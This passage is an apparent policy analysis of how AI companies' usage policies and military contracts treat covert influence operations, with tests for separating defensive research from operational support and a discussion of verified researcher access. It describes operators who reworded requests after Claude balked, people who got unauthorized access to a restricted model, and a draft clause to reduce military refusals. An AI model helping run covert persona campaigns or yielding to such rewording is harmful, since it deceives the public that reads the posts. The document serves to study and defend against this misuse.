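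A candidate may now use Claude to tailor leaflets to particular voters, provided the candidate is honest about where the leaflets come from. Anthropic seems to have decided that most of the harm comes from deception, which is reasonable given that personal details added little to persuasion in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The policy still bans compiling files on people to harass, intimidate or surveil them.

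### How OpenAI's rules differ

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, do not mention influence operations by name. They ban them through a few short lines against deceit, spam, impersonation and "foreign or domestic election interference". These lines are broad enough to cover every OpenAI case described so far, but they make the limits much less clear to a customer.

OpenAI restricts open political activity more strictly than Anthropic does. Its policy forbids political campaigning and lobbying as well as election interference, so on its face a candidate may not use ChatGPT to make even honest leaflets. OpenAI also bans classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, including by inferring sensitive attributes. That would prohibit a user from asking for the likely political leanings of each person in a batch of posts, whatever the purpose. Several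 of Anthropic's rules on personal data depend on the user's purpose, which is fairer to honest users but harder to enforce.

OpenAI requires customers to get its approval before using its models for national security, law enforcement or intelligence. This includes defensive work, so a defence ministry analyst who wants to find Russian fake accounts needs approval, while a university researcher doing the same job apparently doesn't.

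### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese licences

Other companies' rules vary more. Google's December 2024 generative AI policy, Meta's policy for its 2025 Llama 4 models and the licences of the two Chinese models named in the police status reports show the range.

| Policy or licence | Covert influence | Research | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Six detailed rules | No exemption in the section on deceptive campaigns | Tailored contracts possible |
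| OpenAI, November 2026 | General rules on deceit, impersonation and election interference | No general exemption; case-by-case exceptions | National security use needs approval |
| Google, December 2024 | Bans impersonation, and misleading claims about government or elections, if meant to deceive | Exceptions possible for scientific or educational reasons | Separate contracts |
| Meta's Llama 4, 2025 | Bans disinformation and fake engagement | No stated exemption | Bans military use, with an exception for American national security agencies |
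| DeepSeek-R1 and most versions of Qwen2.5 | No rule | No restriction | No restriction |

xAI, which makes the Grok models, had a shorter and more general policy in 2025. It mainly asked users to obey the law, do no harm and respect the product's safeguards.

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba released most versions of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0. Both are standard software licences that allow almost any use if people keep the legal notices. An earlier DeepSeek licence had banned military use and spreading false information to harm others. Dropping those bans probably changed very little, since DeepSeek can't see what anyone does with weights they have downloaded. Similarly, researchers from the Chinese military adapted a Llama model for intelligence work even though Meta's licence forbade military use.

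For an open-weight model, a usage policy is closer to a request than an enforceable rule. It might give the developer grounds to sue an American contractor that violates it, but it won't stop a police unit in China from doing the same.

### Is research exempt?

Anthropic exempts some research explicitly. Its rules on hacking don't prohibit security testing that the system's owner has authorised, and professionals can apply to a Cyber Verification Program for looser safeguards. Biologists have a similar programme. The section on deceptive campaigns contains no explicit exemption for research, and Anthropic names no programme for people who study influence operations.

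Anthropic's rules still allow much research because they ban fake personas only when made "in order to mislead people". For example, a lab that generates a thousand fake posts to train a detector and never publishes them isn't misleading anyone, so the ban doesn't apply.

The policy is less clear about some useful projects. NATO wants better simulators of social media, and a simulator good enough to train defenders might also let somebody rehearse an attack. Its designers would say it isn't a tool "designed to facilitate or enable deceptive campaigns", but a cautious university lawyer might tell them to use another model. Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue secretly with people who had agreed to take part in a study, and the policy doesn't make it obvious whether consent to a study is enough.

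A written exemption would help these researchers, but it would also help people like the Istanbul company that presented its fake accounts as a defence against disinformation. That may be why Anthropic hasn't written one. Google's policy lets it make exceptions for scientific work, which is a sensible compromise, though it leaves researchers dependent on the company's judgement.

### The 2024 exception for intelligence agencies

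In 2024 Anthropic announced contractual exceptions to its usage policy for a few selected government agencies. The exceptions allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, which Anthropic said included identifying covert influence campaigns. An analyst could therefore use Claude to study a Russian network in ways the ordinary policy might forbid, such as tracking what particular people did online.

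Anthropic kept its other restrictions, including those on disinformation campaigns, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. An agency could use Claude to find an influence operation but not to run one. This is still the clearest public limit that any of these companies has set on influence operations for a government customer.

Anthropic's earlier promise about disinformation campaigns probably no longer holds in its original form. Under its current policy, Anthropic may still tailor restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. But the policy doesn't repeat the promise or name anything that such a contract must exclude.

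The 2024 terms look out of date in other ways. They covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's system for matching safeguards to a model's dangers, and the company has since put its most capable models under a stricter tier. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the American military was using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations by February 2026. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was also generating proposed targets for the war with Iran, through a system run by the software company Palantir.

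Proposing targets is hard to reconcile with a ban on "the design or use of weapons", so at least some of the 2024 limits had probably changed for at least one customer. The ban on disinformation campaigns may have remained in place, since nobody has reported a disagreement about it, or Anthropic may have given it up too. In the announcement, Anthropic presented its exceptions as one example of how it adapts its contracts, so it never promised every agency the same terms.

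### What the Pentagon dispute was about

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make its AI contracts allow "any lawful use." In the same memo, according to Tillipman, he also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. American law lets the military run clandestine influence operations abroad, so a provider's ban on fake personas is one such constraint.

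Anthropic refused to accept those terms because it wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Neither exclusion concerns what the military tells foreigners, or under whose name, so the rules on influence operations abroad would have been no clearer if the Pentagon had accepted both. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work and had never objected to a particular military operation.

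Hegseth announced on February 27 that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never applied to an American company. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Google and xAI also agreed to put their models on classified networks.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have so far split on the designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Press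 Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Anthropic said it was considering its options, including asking the full court to review the ruling.

In a case that wasn't about influence operations, the appeals court majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to treat a supplier as a risk after the supplier refused certain uses. A provider that insisted on a ban on covert foreign influence could presumably get the same treatment. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic says its designation as a risk has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so other companies have a good reason not to insist on such a ban.

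### What the contracts leave open

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a deal worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the military. The prototypes' uses ranged from warfighting and automated decisions to logistics and intelligence.

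The companies also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and join exercises with its staff. Google was to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI, with information similar to that in a public threat report.

The Intercept's account of the documents doesn't mention psychological operations or influence campaigns. This is weak evidence about whether the contracts allow them, because the general wording would cover almost anything that gives a "military advantage" and the government blacked out the descriptions of several later additions.

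A February 2026 amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations. One of these, US Special Operations Command, has sought AI agents to influence foreign audiences. There is no evidence that an OpenAI engineer has worked there or on anything like those agents. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The documents The Intercept received for Google's and xAI's deals have no such section.

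Two of the documents included a provision for OpenAI to minimise how often its models refused military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. Even so, the drafts suggest that someone in the negotiations regarded refusals as a defect.

OpenAI has published some of the terms of its Pentagon deal. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), they forbid the military to use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to run high-stakes automated systems that track behaviour. After public criticism, OpenAI added that the military would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". It also said that the Defense Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National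 Security Agency, would need a new agreement.

None of the three limits in these terms would have prohibited the secret American campaign against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. The campaign misled foreign civilians, but it involved no surveillance of Americans, no weapons and no automated decisions about anybody's rights.

OpenAI's Principles for National Security Partnerships, which apply to governments generally, also don't mention covert influence on foreign populations. They rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without proper human judgement (including decisions to use force), and attempts to evade the law or oversight. They also forbid fabricating evidence, but only in a passage about domestic surveillance.

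The principles also explicitly allow offensive operations. OpenAI argues against basing limits on the distinction between offence and defence, because people can describe the same operation as either. This is a fair point about influence operations in particular, since the Pentagon, China and Russia have all presented theirs as a response to somebody else's.

OpenAI's ordinary ban on deceit and impersonation might still apply to the Pentagon, unless the contract overrides it. Its public policy allows exceptions for approved partners when the company considers a use beneficial to society. OpenAI plans to decide these exceptions case by case and build up precedents. But it promises to share those precedents only within the company, so the public may never learn how it ruled on fake accounts.

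### Who interprets the limits

The effect of even a clear written limit depends on who interprets it. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, argues that OpenAI tied its limits to existing laws and Pentagon policies, so the Pentagon is usually the first to interpret them and often the only one. Anthropic wanted to write the prohibitions itself and keep the power to enforce them. An anonymous source familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the Pentagon offered Anthropic some of its preferred wording, but that Anthropic thought the department could still set the limits aside when it wished.

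A company that thinks the military has broken its contract can complain, sue or withdraw, but all of these take time. A remedy that arrives six months later is nearly useless against an influence operation, because the posts have already gone out and anyone who was going to read them has done so.

OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It runs the models in the cloud, controls monitoring through what it calls a safety stack, and involves staff with security clearances. The stack includes classifiers, programs that flag or block forbidden uses. Unlike a contract clause, this system could enforce a ban on covert personas before anything was published, if OpenAI decided to impose one.

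But Tillipman points out that nobody has explained what happens when the safety stack blocks something lawful. The January memo suggests the Pentagon would expect the block to be removed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

Classified work also removes a check on influence operations, which is the AI provider's ability to disclose them publicly. OpenAI can publish what a police user in China asked ChatGPT to write, but staff with security clearances couldn't legally tell the public if they saw an American military unit drafting posts under fake Filipino identities.

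### What "lawful" covers

Much depends on the word "lawful", and American law forbids very little in influence operations aimed at foreigners.

In section 1631 of the defence authorization act for 2020, passed in December 2019, Congress affirmed that the defence secretary may conduct military operations in the information environment, including clandestine ones, to defend the United States, its allies and its interests. The provision covers influence outside war zones but doesn't approve any particular operation.

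It also classes clandestine operations of this kind as "traditional military activity", which exempts them from the approval and reporting procedure for covert action. American law defines covert action as activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must approve each covert action in a written finding and report it to Congress's intelligence committees. The Pentagon can instead approve a clandestine influence campaign through its own chain of command, and it briefs the defence committees on such work every quarter.

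Americans have more protection. The law bars covert action intended to influence political processes, public opinion, policies or media in the United States. This rule doesn't directly cover the clandestine military operations, because they no longer count as covert action, but a separate law prohibits the Pentagon from spending money on propaganda inside the country unless Congress specifically authorises it. Posts on X cross borders easily, so some Americans will see material meant for foreigners, but the bar on covert action depends on the government's intent rather than on who reads the material.

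The Philippine campaign began a few months after Congress passed the 2019 provision. It's hard to point to an American law that it clearly broke. The Philippines could have judged it illegal under its own law, but "any lawful use" in a Pentagon contract is unlikely to refer to Philippine law.

International law doesn't fill the gap. No treaty bans propaganda in general. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, but the United States ratified it with a reservation to protect free speech. States may not intervene coercively in one another's internal affairs, but lawyers disagree about when a lie amounts to coercion. Changing the vote count in a foreign election would almost certainly be coercive, but it is much less clear whether running fake accounts to persuade voters would be.

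The law is even more permissive in wartime. Armies may use ruses, such as the false radio traffic in the earlier example of the commander with one reserve force. They may not fake a surrender in order to attack, or threaten violence mainly to terrorise civilians. Most of what writers on reflexive control describe would be legal on a battlefield.

### Should a provider defer to the law?

OpenAI gives the best argument for deferring. In a democracy, voters choose and can replace the people who decide how the armed forces behave, but nobody elected OpenAI. If democratic governments can't use powerful AI while authoritarian ones can, the balance of power may shift towards unaccountable governments. Amodei agrees with much of this and accepts that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

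There are practical reasons too. A provider sees a few prompts and usually lacks the intelligence behind them, so it may block a message that would have persuaded enemy soldiers to surrender. Katsas's opinion raised the possibility of an overly restricted model shutting down and causing an important operation to fail. And a refusal may achieve little if the military can switch to another supplier. Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would effectively offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. (He was predicting a rival's behaviour, so this isn't evidence of xAI's actual terms.)

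Deferring to the law is in one way easier to defend for foreign influence than for domestic surveillance. Amodei argues that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. But Congress considered clandestine influence operations in 2019 and affirmed them, so a company that forbids them isn't filling a gap in the law.

Still, Congress did this three years before ChatGPT, when covert campaigns took a lot of staff, which limited how many anyone could run. If a few officers can now run one with a model, the same legal permission covers far more activity than Congress probably had in mind. Amodei's argument applies here too, though less strongly.

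More seriously, the argument from democracy doesn't apply to the people being deceived. Filipinos who read false claims about a vaccine in 2020 couldn't vote in American elections, and American voters didn't know about the campaign, so they couldn't hold anyone responsible for it. The Pentagon's later promise of better oversight also suggests its internal controls had not worked very well.

A provider that announces its limits before signing a contract is choosing what to sell, not overruling a general. The military can still buy from someone else, and Amodei accepted that this was the Pentagon's right. Early notice also answers most of Katsas's worry, since nobody would plan an operation that depended on a use the contract had excluded from the start.

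Tillipman would prefer Congress and the courts to settle these questions, because contracts bind only the parties, who can renegotiate them in a weekend. She is right that a statute would be better. But Congress seems unlikely to restrict influence operations abroad soon, because it affirmed them so recently, and the companies have to decide what to sell in the meantime.

On balance, deferring to lawful authority makes sense for most military uses and is least convincing for operations that deceive foreign civilians. A provider could forbid only those operations, by refusing to help anyone, including its own government, pose as ordinary people to mislead another country's public. The military could still use the model to write leaflets under its own name, deceive enemy commanders and find hostile campaigns. Krewson and Clarke propose much the same limits for NATO, even though they accept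 influencing opponents.

Such a rule would hurt the provider, perhaps badly after the September ruling, and a determined command could run the campaign with another model. But it would at least stop a company that bans Emirati and Chinese operators for running fake accounts from selling its models for the same purpose at home. Anthropic's 2024 announcement came close to such a rule by banning disinformation campaigns even for intelligence agencies. Neither Anthropic's current policy nor OpenAI's principles contain an equivalent.

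## How to tell defensive research from operational support

The cover story for the Malaysian election platform that Anthropic tracks as GTG-84005 was that it countered disinformation, which an AI company would normally want to support. In their own documentation, the platform's makers called it a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

Besides running fake accounts and targeting voters, the operators had Claude rewrite real Malaysian journalism for a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, which published it under invented bylines. The site also carried articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, with the source removed. A genuine counter-disinformation tool would be designed to detect these practices. The operators also produced dossiers of allegations against named people, and Claude found no support for the allegations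 when it researched them.

Asking the operators for more detail might not have helped. An honest monitoring tool would also need dashboards that track accounts, a database of constituencies and a system for collecting news. The operators sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. If they had won it, they could have shown Anthropic a real government client with an obvious reason to look for fake accounts. Claude balked at wording that openly suggested a psychological operation, but the operators could change their wording without changing the product.

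A provider therefore needs to consider more than the stated purpose. It could judge a request by its topic, the user's identity, the output requested or the user's conduct over time. Disinformation researchers have faced a similar choice. François's *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019) divides the problem into manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content, and Brookings later published a proposal to add distribution. According to Democracy Digest's *A Disinformation ABC*, a transatlantic working group advised policymakers to concentrate on actors and behaviour, because much of the content may be protected speech. An AI company can refuse to write legal text, but it also has difficulty judging requests by content, because most of the text that influence operators want is legal and much of it is unremarkable.

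### Judging by topic

A topic filter looks for subjects such as propaganda, fake accounts or cognitive warfare. It takes little compute and runs before the model answers. Some operators are easy to detect this way because they use explicit terms. The Bangladeshi operator connected to Claude through a program named "fake_news_3.py", and the Iranian users discussed their "soft war" by name.

But honest people discuss these subjects far more often than operators do. Cyfluence Research Center (2026), for example, compared two nationally representative surveys in an assessment of foreign manipulation in Malaysia and wrote about "cognitive threat dynamics". The assessment covers the same country as GTG-84005 and uses much the same language as the platform's cover story, so a filter that flagged the cover story would probably flag the assessment too.

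Even a very accurate filter would mostly flag the wrong people. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to operators. Its filter catches 95% of the operators and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Operators | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,094 accounts the filter flags, only 95, or about 0.9%, belong to operators. Catching the five operators it misses would barely raise that share. Reducing false alarms would help far more, because honest users outnumber operators by about 10,000 to one. For half the flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 10,500.

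Whether this is acceptable depends on what the provider does with the flags. Reviewing each flagged account for ten minutes would take about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, which is expensive but possible for a large company. Banning them all would remove about 105 honest users for each operator.

Most of the 9,999 would be researchers, journalists and students who work on influence operations, so the filter would hinder the people best placed to expose such operations. It could also miss an operator such as the Kenyan marketer, whose posts were about electricity prices.

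### Judging by identity

A provider often can't judge a request, such as the one to summarise a town's social media posts, without knowing who sent it. This is the best argument for checking identity. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that a model's only information about its user is usually what the user types, which anyone can make up. An identity document or a university's confirmation is harder to fake. Identity checks cost under $2 per user and leave a record that investigators can use later.

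OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives an example from computer security. Someone who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may want to fix the code or to break into a system that runs it. It therefore helps to know that the user works on a hospital's security team.

Identity checks are much less useful when operators work for real companies, like the Istanbul technology company behind GTG-84005 or the French advertising agency with the fake news sites. Such firms could presumably supply a registration number, an address and a passport, which would establish who they were but not that they were running fake accounts.

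Providers are just as likely to mistake a researcher for an operator as the reverse. A researcher who exposes her own government's propaganda may have good reasons to use a false name and hide her location, which operators also do.

### Judging by the thing requested

A provider can also judge a request by what the output could be used for, regardless of who the user is. The Kenyan marketer used the same template for his batches of tweets whether he was advertising shops or praising the energy minister, so the form of the request revealed more than its subject. Very few people have an honest need for 50 comments that appear to come from 50 unconnected citizens. This test works on a user's first request, when the provider has no history to check.

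However, operations also need a lot of ordinary writing. According to OpenAI, the Rybar-linked user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services into English and edit a proposal. Translation and editing are among the most common uses of language models. In that case the documents' content revealed the purpose, but a price list for renting a hall would have looked innocent even if the same campaign needed the hall.

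Wybitul describes a related weakness, in which someone splits a harmful task into questions that are each harmless. A model that refused every question that might be part of such a task would be useless for politics and journalism.

Defenders sometimes need output that looks harmful. For example, they train detectors of fake comments on fake comments, so a provider that refuses to write any may help people running influence operations avoid being caught.

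### Judging by conduct

Conduct is the most informative test, because an influence operation has to do certain things that most research doesn't. A provider could look for four signs:

- The user hides who is paying for a message or who wrote it.
- The work concerns real people or communities whom the user intends to influence.
- The user maintains many personas that are supposed to look independent.
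- The output goes to software that publishes it.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Speechwriters hide their authorship, biographers compile files on real politicians, novelists invent dozens of characters, and charities schedule their posts. But GTG-84005 showed all four signs, and it's difficult to think of an honest project that would. The Bangladeshi operator came close to showing all four, with false stories for rural voters and a second program that scheduled YouTube videos up to a month ahead.

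Adding a conduct check greatly improves the earlier sum. Suppose investigators examine the 10,094 flagged accounts for these signs, and the check correctly identifies 80% of the operators while clearing 99% of the honest users. They are left with 76 operators and about 100 honest users, so about 43% of the remaining suspects are operators. A person can examine 176 accounts carefully. (This assumes that the honest users who set off the topic filter are no more likely than other people to fail the conduct check. In practice some would be, since disinformation researchers do collect fake personas.)

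Judging users by their conduct takes time. An operator may have published hundreds of articles before the pattern is clear, and someone who makes a single request has no pattern. The provider also has to keep conversations and sometimes have staff read them, which honest users may reasonably dislike.

A single provider may also see too little of a user's activity to judge it. OpenAI notes that operators may use different AI models at different points in their work, so one company might see only the translation and another only the pictures. Providers can share information, but only after someone becomes suspicious.

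Providers should therefore usually decide difficult cases by the user's conduct, and use the other tests to choose which cases to examine. When the user has no history, the best substitute is what they request.

### Six requests

The table applies the tests to six requests that a provider might plausibly receive. The last column gives a suggested answer.

| Request | Topic | Thing requested | Most important fact | Answer |
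|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a published Chinese doctrine text | Suspicious | Harmless | The text is already public | Help |
| Write synthetic propaganda to train a detector | Suspicious | Usable in an operation | Whether anyone will publish it | Disputed; usually help |
| Simulate an audience for an exercise | Suspicious | Could serve as a rehearsal | Whether it models a real audience for a real message | Disputed; depends on the details |
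| Draft a rebuttal that a government will sign | Ordinary | Harmless if accurate | The government is named as the speaker | Help |
| Write covert counter-messages for an allied ministry | Ordinary | Posts from invented people | The ministry is hidden | Disputed; refuse |
| Polish an operation's status report | Varies | Ordinary editing | The operation is live and the user is part of it | Refuse |

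The translation is the easiest case, although almost any topic filter would flag it. Analysts need to read what the Chinese military publishes, and a hostile reader gains little from an English version of a text that Chinese officers already have, so the user's identity hardly matters. The answer would be different for an unpublished plan that the user's own team was about to carry out.

A signed rebuttal is fairly easy to judge. If a foreign ministry wants to answer a false story about its soldiers and will publish the reply on its own website, readers know who is speaking and can discount the reply accordingly. The model should still check the claims, because governments also lie under their own names. If the ministry later asks for 30 versions to post from accounts with no visible connection to it, the model should treat that as a different kind of request, because readers would no longer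 know who is speaking.

Polishing a status report is operational support when the user is reporting on a live operation to the people who run it, as in the Takaichi case. This is true even if the model only corrects the prose and nobody outside the office will read the report. A historian might ask for help with the same document after it leaked. A provider can often tell the two users apart because the historian has one old report, while the operator returns with new figures and asks for a tone that will please his superiors.

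### The three that stay disputed

Requests for synthetic propaganda for a detector are hard to classify because the research requires realistic examples, which an influence operation could also use. The surveillance vendor's account that produced Arabic briefings is one example. Anthropic writes that the roughly 255 synthetic accounts in that case suggest a stock of fake accounts for later use. But in a list of handles from the same case, it describes them as part of a synthetic training corpus and doesn't think anyone had used them operationally. Both may be true, since a company can train software on fake accounts and then deploy them. If Anthropic couldn't rule out either explanation after reading the conversations, it couldn't have done so from the first request.

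Helping still usually seems right when a researcher wants invented posts to train a detector. A few hundred posts would be of little use to an operator, who could get them from an open-weight model, but a researcher who can't get them may have to abandon the project or use a worse model. A provider can also reduce the risk by asking the researcher to accept posts about past or fictional events, though a detector trained on a fictional election may do worse on a real one. For posts about a vote next week that name real candidates, a provider could reasonably require evidence of who the researcher is and where the data will be stored.

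The dispute over simulated audiences is also about realism. A military staff in Latvia might want to practise responding to a rumour about a power cut. An invented town with simulated residents would let press officers practise answering quickly and admitting what they don't know. Modelling the Russian-speaking residents of a real town to find out which of ten messages influences them most is much closer to planning a campaign. The staff may object, perhaps rightly, that the invented town teaches them too little about the place they have to defend.

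No natural line separates simulating an audience for research from rehearsing an operation. Both use the same software, and somebody can use the research results in an operation a year later. The recruiter who targeted Uyghurs in Syria had Claude simulate a single reader, an Arabic-speaking expert, to check his messages. This was operational support because real people were about to receive those messages. A provider could therefore help simulate invented populations, be stricter about real ones, and refuse when the user also has a list of recipients.

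People mostly disagree about which covert counter-messages to allow, rather than how to classify the requests. Suppose an allied country's health ministry asks for 200 comments correcting a rumour that a vaccine causes infertility, which it will post from accounts posing as local mothers. Every comment would be true, but this would still be an influence operation because the mothers don't exist and the ministry is hiding its role.

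The best argument for helping is that people who believe the rumour may distrust the ministry, so a signed correction could fail and some of them could die. This is a serious argument, but the provider has to trust the ministry's account of the facts and the emergency, and the Pentagon also described its campaign against Chinese vaccines as a response to somebody else's lies. If anyone exposed the false mothers, residents would have a new reason to distrust the vaccine. A provider can refuse this request and still offer to help local doctors write under their own names, with the ministry's support disclosed. Better detection can't settle whether an ally's legal authority should override such a refusal, because that is a question about contracts.

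### Verified access for researchers

Providers already loosen some safeguards for people who verify their identity, mainly in computer security. Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025) call this approach "differential access" in *Asymmetry by Design*, and it aims to give defenders better tools than attackers have. IAPS, the think tank that published the paper, describes three levels: promoting access to low-risk abilities, managing access to medium-risk ones, and denying access to the rest by default.

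OpenAI launched its trusted access scheme for cyber defence in February 2026 and by April was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Members in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI has a similar arrangement in biology, where eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for a specialised research model since September, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

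Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the requirements in more detail.

| Tier | What it permits | Who can apply | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business details; a description of the work |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also background checks and evidence of professional testing |
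| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also permission to test such systems; a review involving the US government |

The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, and it bans election interference in every tier. A disinformation researcher with Defense Access could analyse malware but would get no extra help with a set of fake comments.

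*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that AI companies could review a statement of intended use, much as universities review biological research that could be misused. Providers could adapt much of this process for influence research. A doctoral student might show identification and describe her project, and a laboratory that wanted thousands of synthetic posts might also need a named supervisor and rules for storing them. The provider would then compare what the researcher did with what she had proposed. This makes it much easier to judge her conduct, because a project whose posts were supposed to stay in a dataset shouldn't need a connection to the social network X.

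Anthropic's distinction between a customer's own work and work for clients would be especially useful. An approved security firm needs separate permission for each service or product it offers to others. In one permitted arrangement, the firm's staff use Claude and clients receive only the finished work. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt Claude. GTG-84005 was a platform that its makers sold to clients. Under a similar rule, they would have had to declare those clients or break the terms. If they hadn't declared them, Anthropic could have removed the makers for that alone, without proving what they intended.

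The permission rule used in security testing is harder to apply to research on influence. Anthropic requires in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system has approved each test. A bank can let people attack its own computers, but nobody can give permission to manipulate a town on behalf of its residents. The closest equivalent is the consent of study participants, checked by an ethics board. That would cover an experiment like the one Velez and colleagues ran, but not a ministry that wants to test messages on the public.

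Evidence of professional background is a smaller problem. A security firm can show recognised certificates or flaws it has publicly reported. Influence researchers can show publications and past investigations, but these take longer to judge and favour people who are already well known.

Wybitul argues that verification can leave everyone better off if a provider asks for it only where it would otherwise refuse. Honest users can then accept the refusal, as they do now, or prove who they are and get an answer. This holds as long as the provider doesn't change what it refuses. Once a verification programme exists, though, a cautious provider may start requiring verification for borderline requests it used to answer for anyone.

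His stricter proposal, to refuse all ambiguous requests from unverified users, would work badly for influence research. He estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, but writing that might persuade somebody about politics is a much larger and vaguer category, which includes most opinion columns. Verification makes sense for requests for large synthetic datasets and models of real audiences, but students shouldn't have to verify their identity to ask how propaganda works.

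### What verification would cost

Limiting access to selected institutions would often exclude the people with the best local knowledge. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions with service agreements with the company. When Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview to help defenders secure their software, about 40 technology firms and institutions got access, but most governments and central banks did not, according to Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*, which summarises reporting by Rest of World.

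A similar pattern would be worse in influence research. All Eyes on Wagner, which tipped off Anthropic about the operator in Bangui, is not a large university or a security company. A small group in Bangui or Dhaka might read the local language perfectly but lack a supervisor with a recognised title, a budget for secure computers, or a government willing to register it.

Less demanding rules would reduce the problem. Anthropic already lets individuals apply for its lowest tier and aims to answer them within two days. Small testing firms without the usual accreditation can apply for its middle tier with other evidence, including a client reference. An influence programme could similarly accept a reference from an established newsroom. But some researchers would still be safest staying out. Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and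 a list of people studying a government's fake accounts would be very valuable to that government.

People who never applied for access can also get it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where to find the model. The group reportedly didn't use the model for attacks, and Anthropic found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

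Ordinary theft may be the bigger danger. A verified researcher's account would be worth stealing for the access it gives. In one hacking case in Anthropic's September report, criminals stole a company's AI access keys and used one of them for about three weeks to attack others. Another group set up fake resellers of Claude and harvested the login details of anyone who signed up.

Leaks would probably do less damage here than in computer security. A stolen hacking model may find a flaw that nobody else knows about, while a stolen account with permission to write fake comments would give an operator something that open-weight models already do well. The benefits are also smaller, because a researcher who meets a refusal can download one of those models too. These points favour a programme with few requirements, since the risk doesn't justify an elaborate one.

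The most uncomfortable drawback is having to judge governments. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page said that, in deciding whether to give an organisation access, Anthropic considered the legal environment, whether somebody could divert the tools, and whether a government could compel access to them. It also took more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but in practice they require a company in California to decide which countries' courts and security services it trusts.

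For influence research, those criteria could produce odd results. They would count against a defence ministry's laboratory that only looks for foreign fake accounts, but not against an advertising agency with no government clients. And if an influence programme gave the American government the same role it has in reviewing the highest cyber tier, a Philippine university that wanted to study the Pentagon's fake accounts would have to ask that government for approval.

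OpenAI is more reluctant to make such judgements. It writes that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and prefers objective criteria and automated identity checks. These methods work reasonably well for confirming an applicant's identity, but somebody still has to make the political choice of whether a verified ministry employee is defending the public or manipulating it.

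Leaving the choice to governments has some advantages. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* argues that AI companies design these schemes without a full view of the threats, whereas the American government has classified intelligence. This argument is stronger for computer security than for influence, where governments are often the suspects. An independent panel of researchers from several countries would be slower and know less, but it could apply the same rules to an American ministry and a Malaysian one. Its members could judge the project rather than the applicant's foreign policy by asking who will see the output, whether those people have agreed to take part, and whether anyone will be misled about who is speaking.
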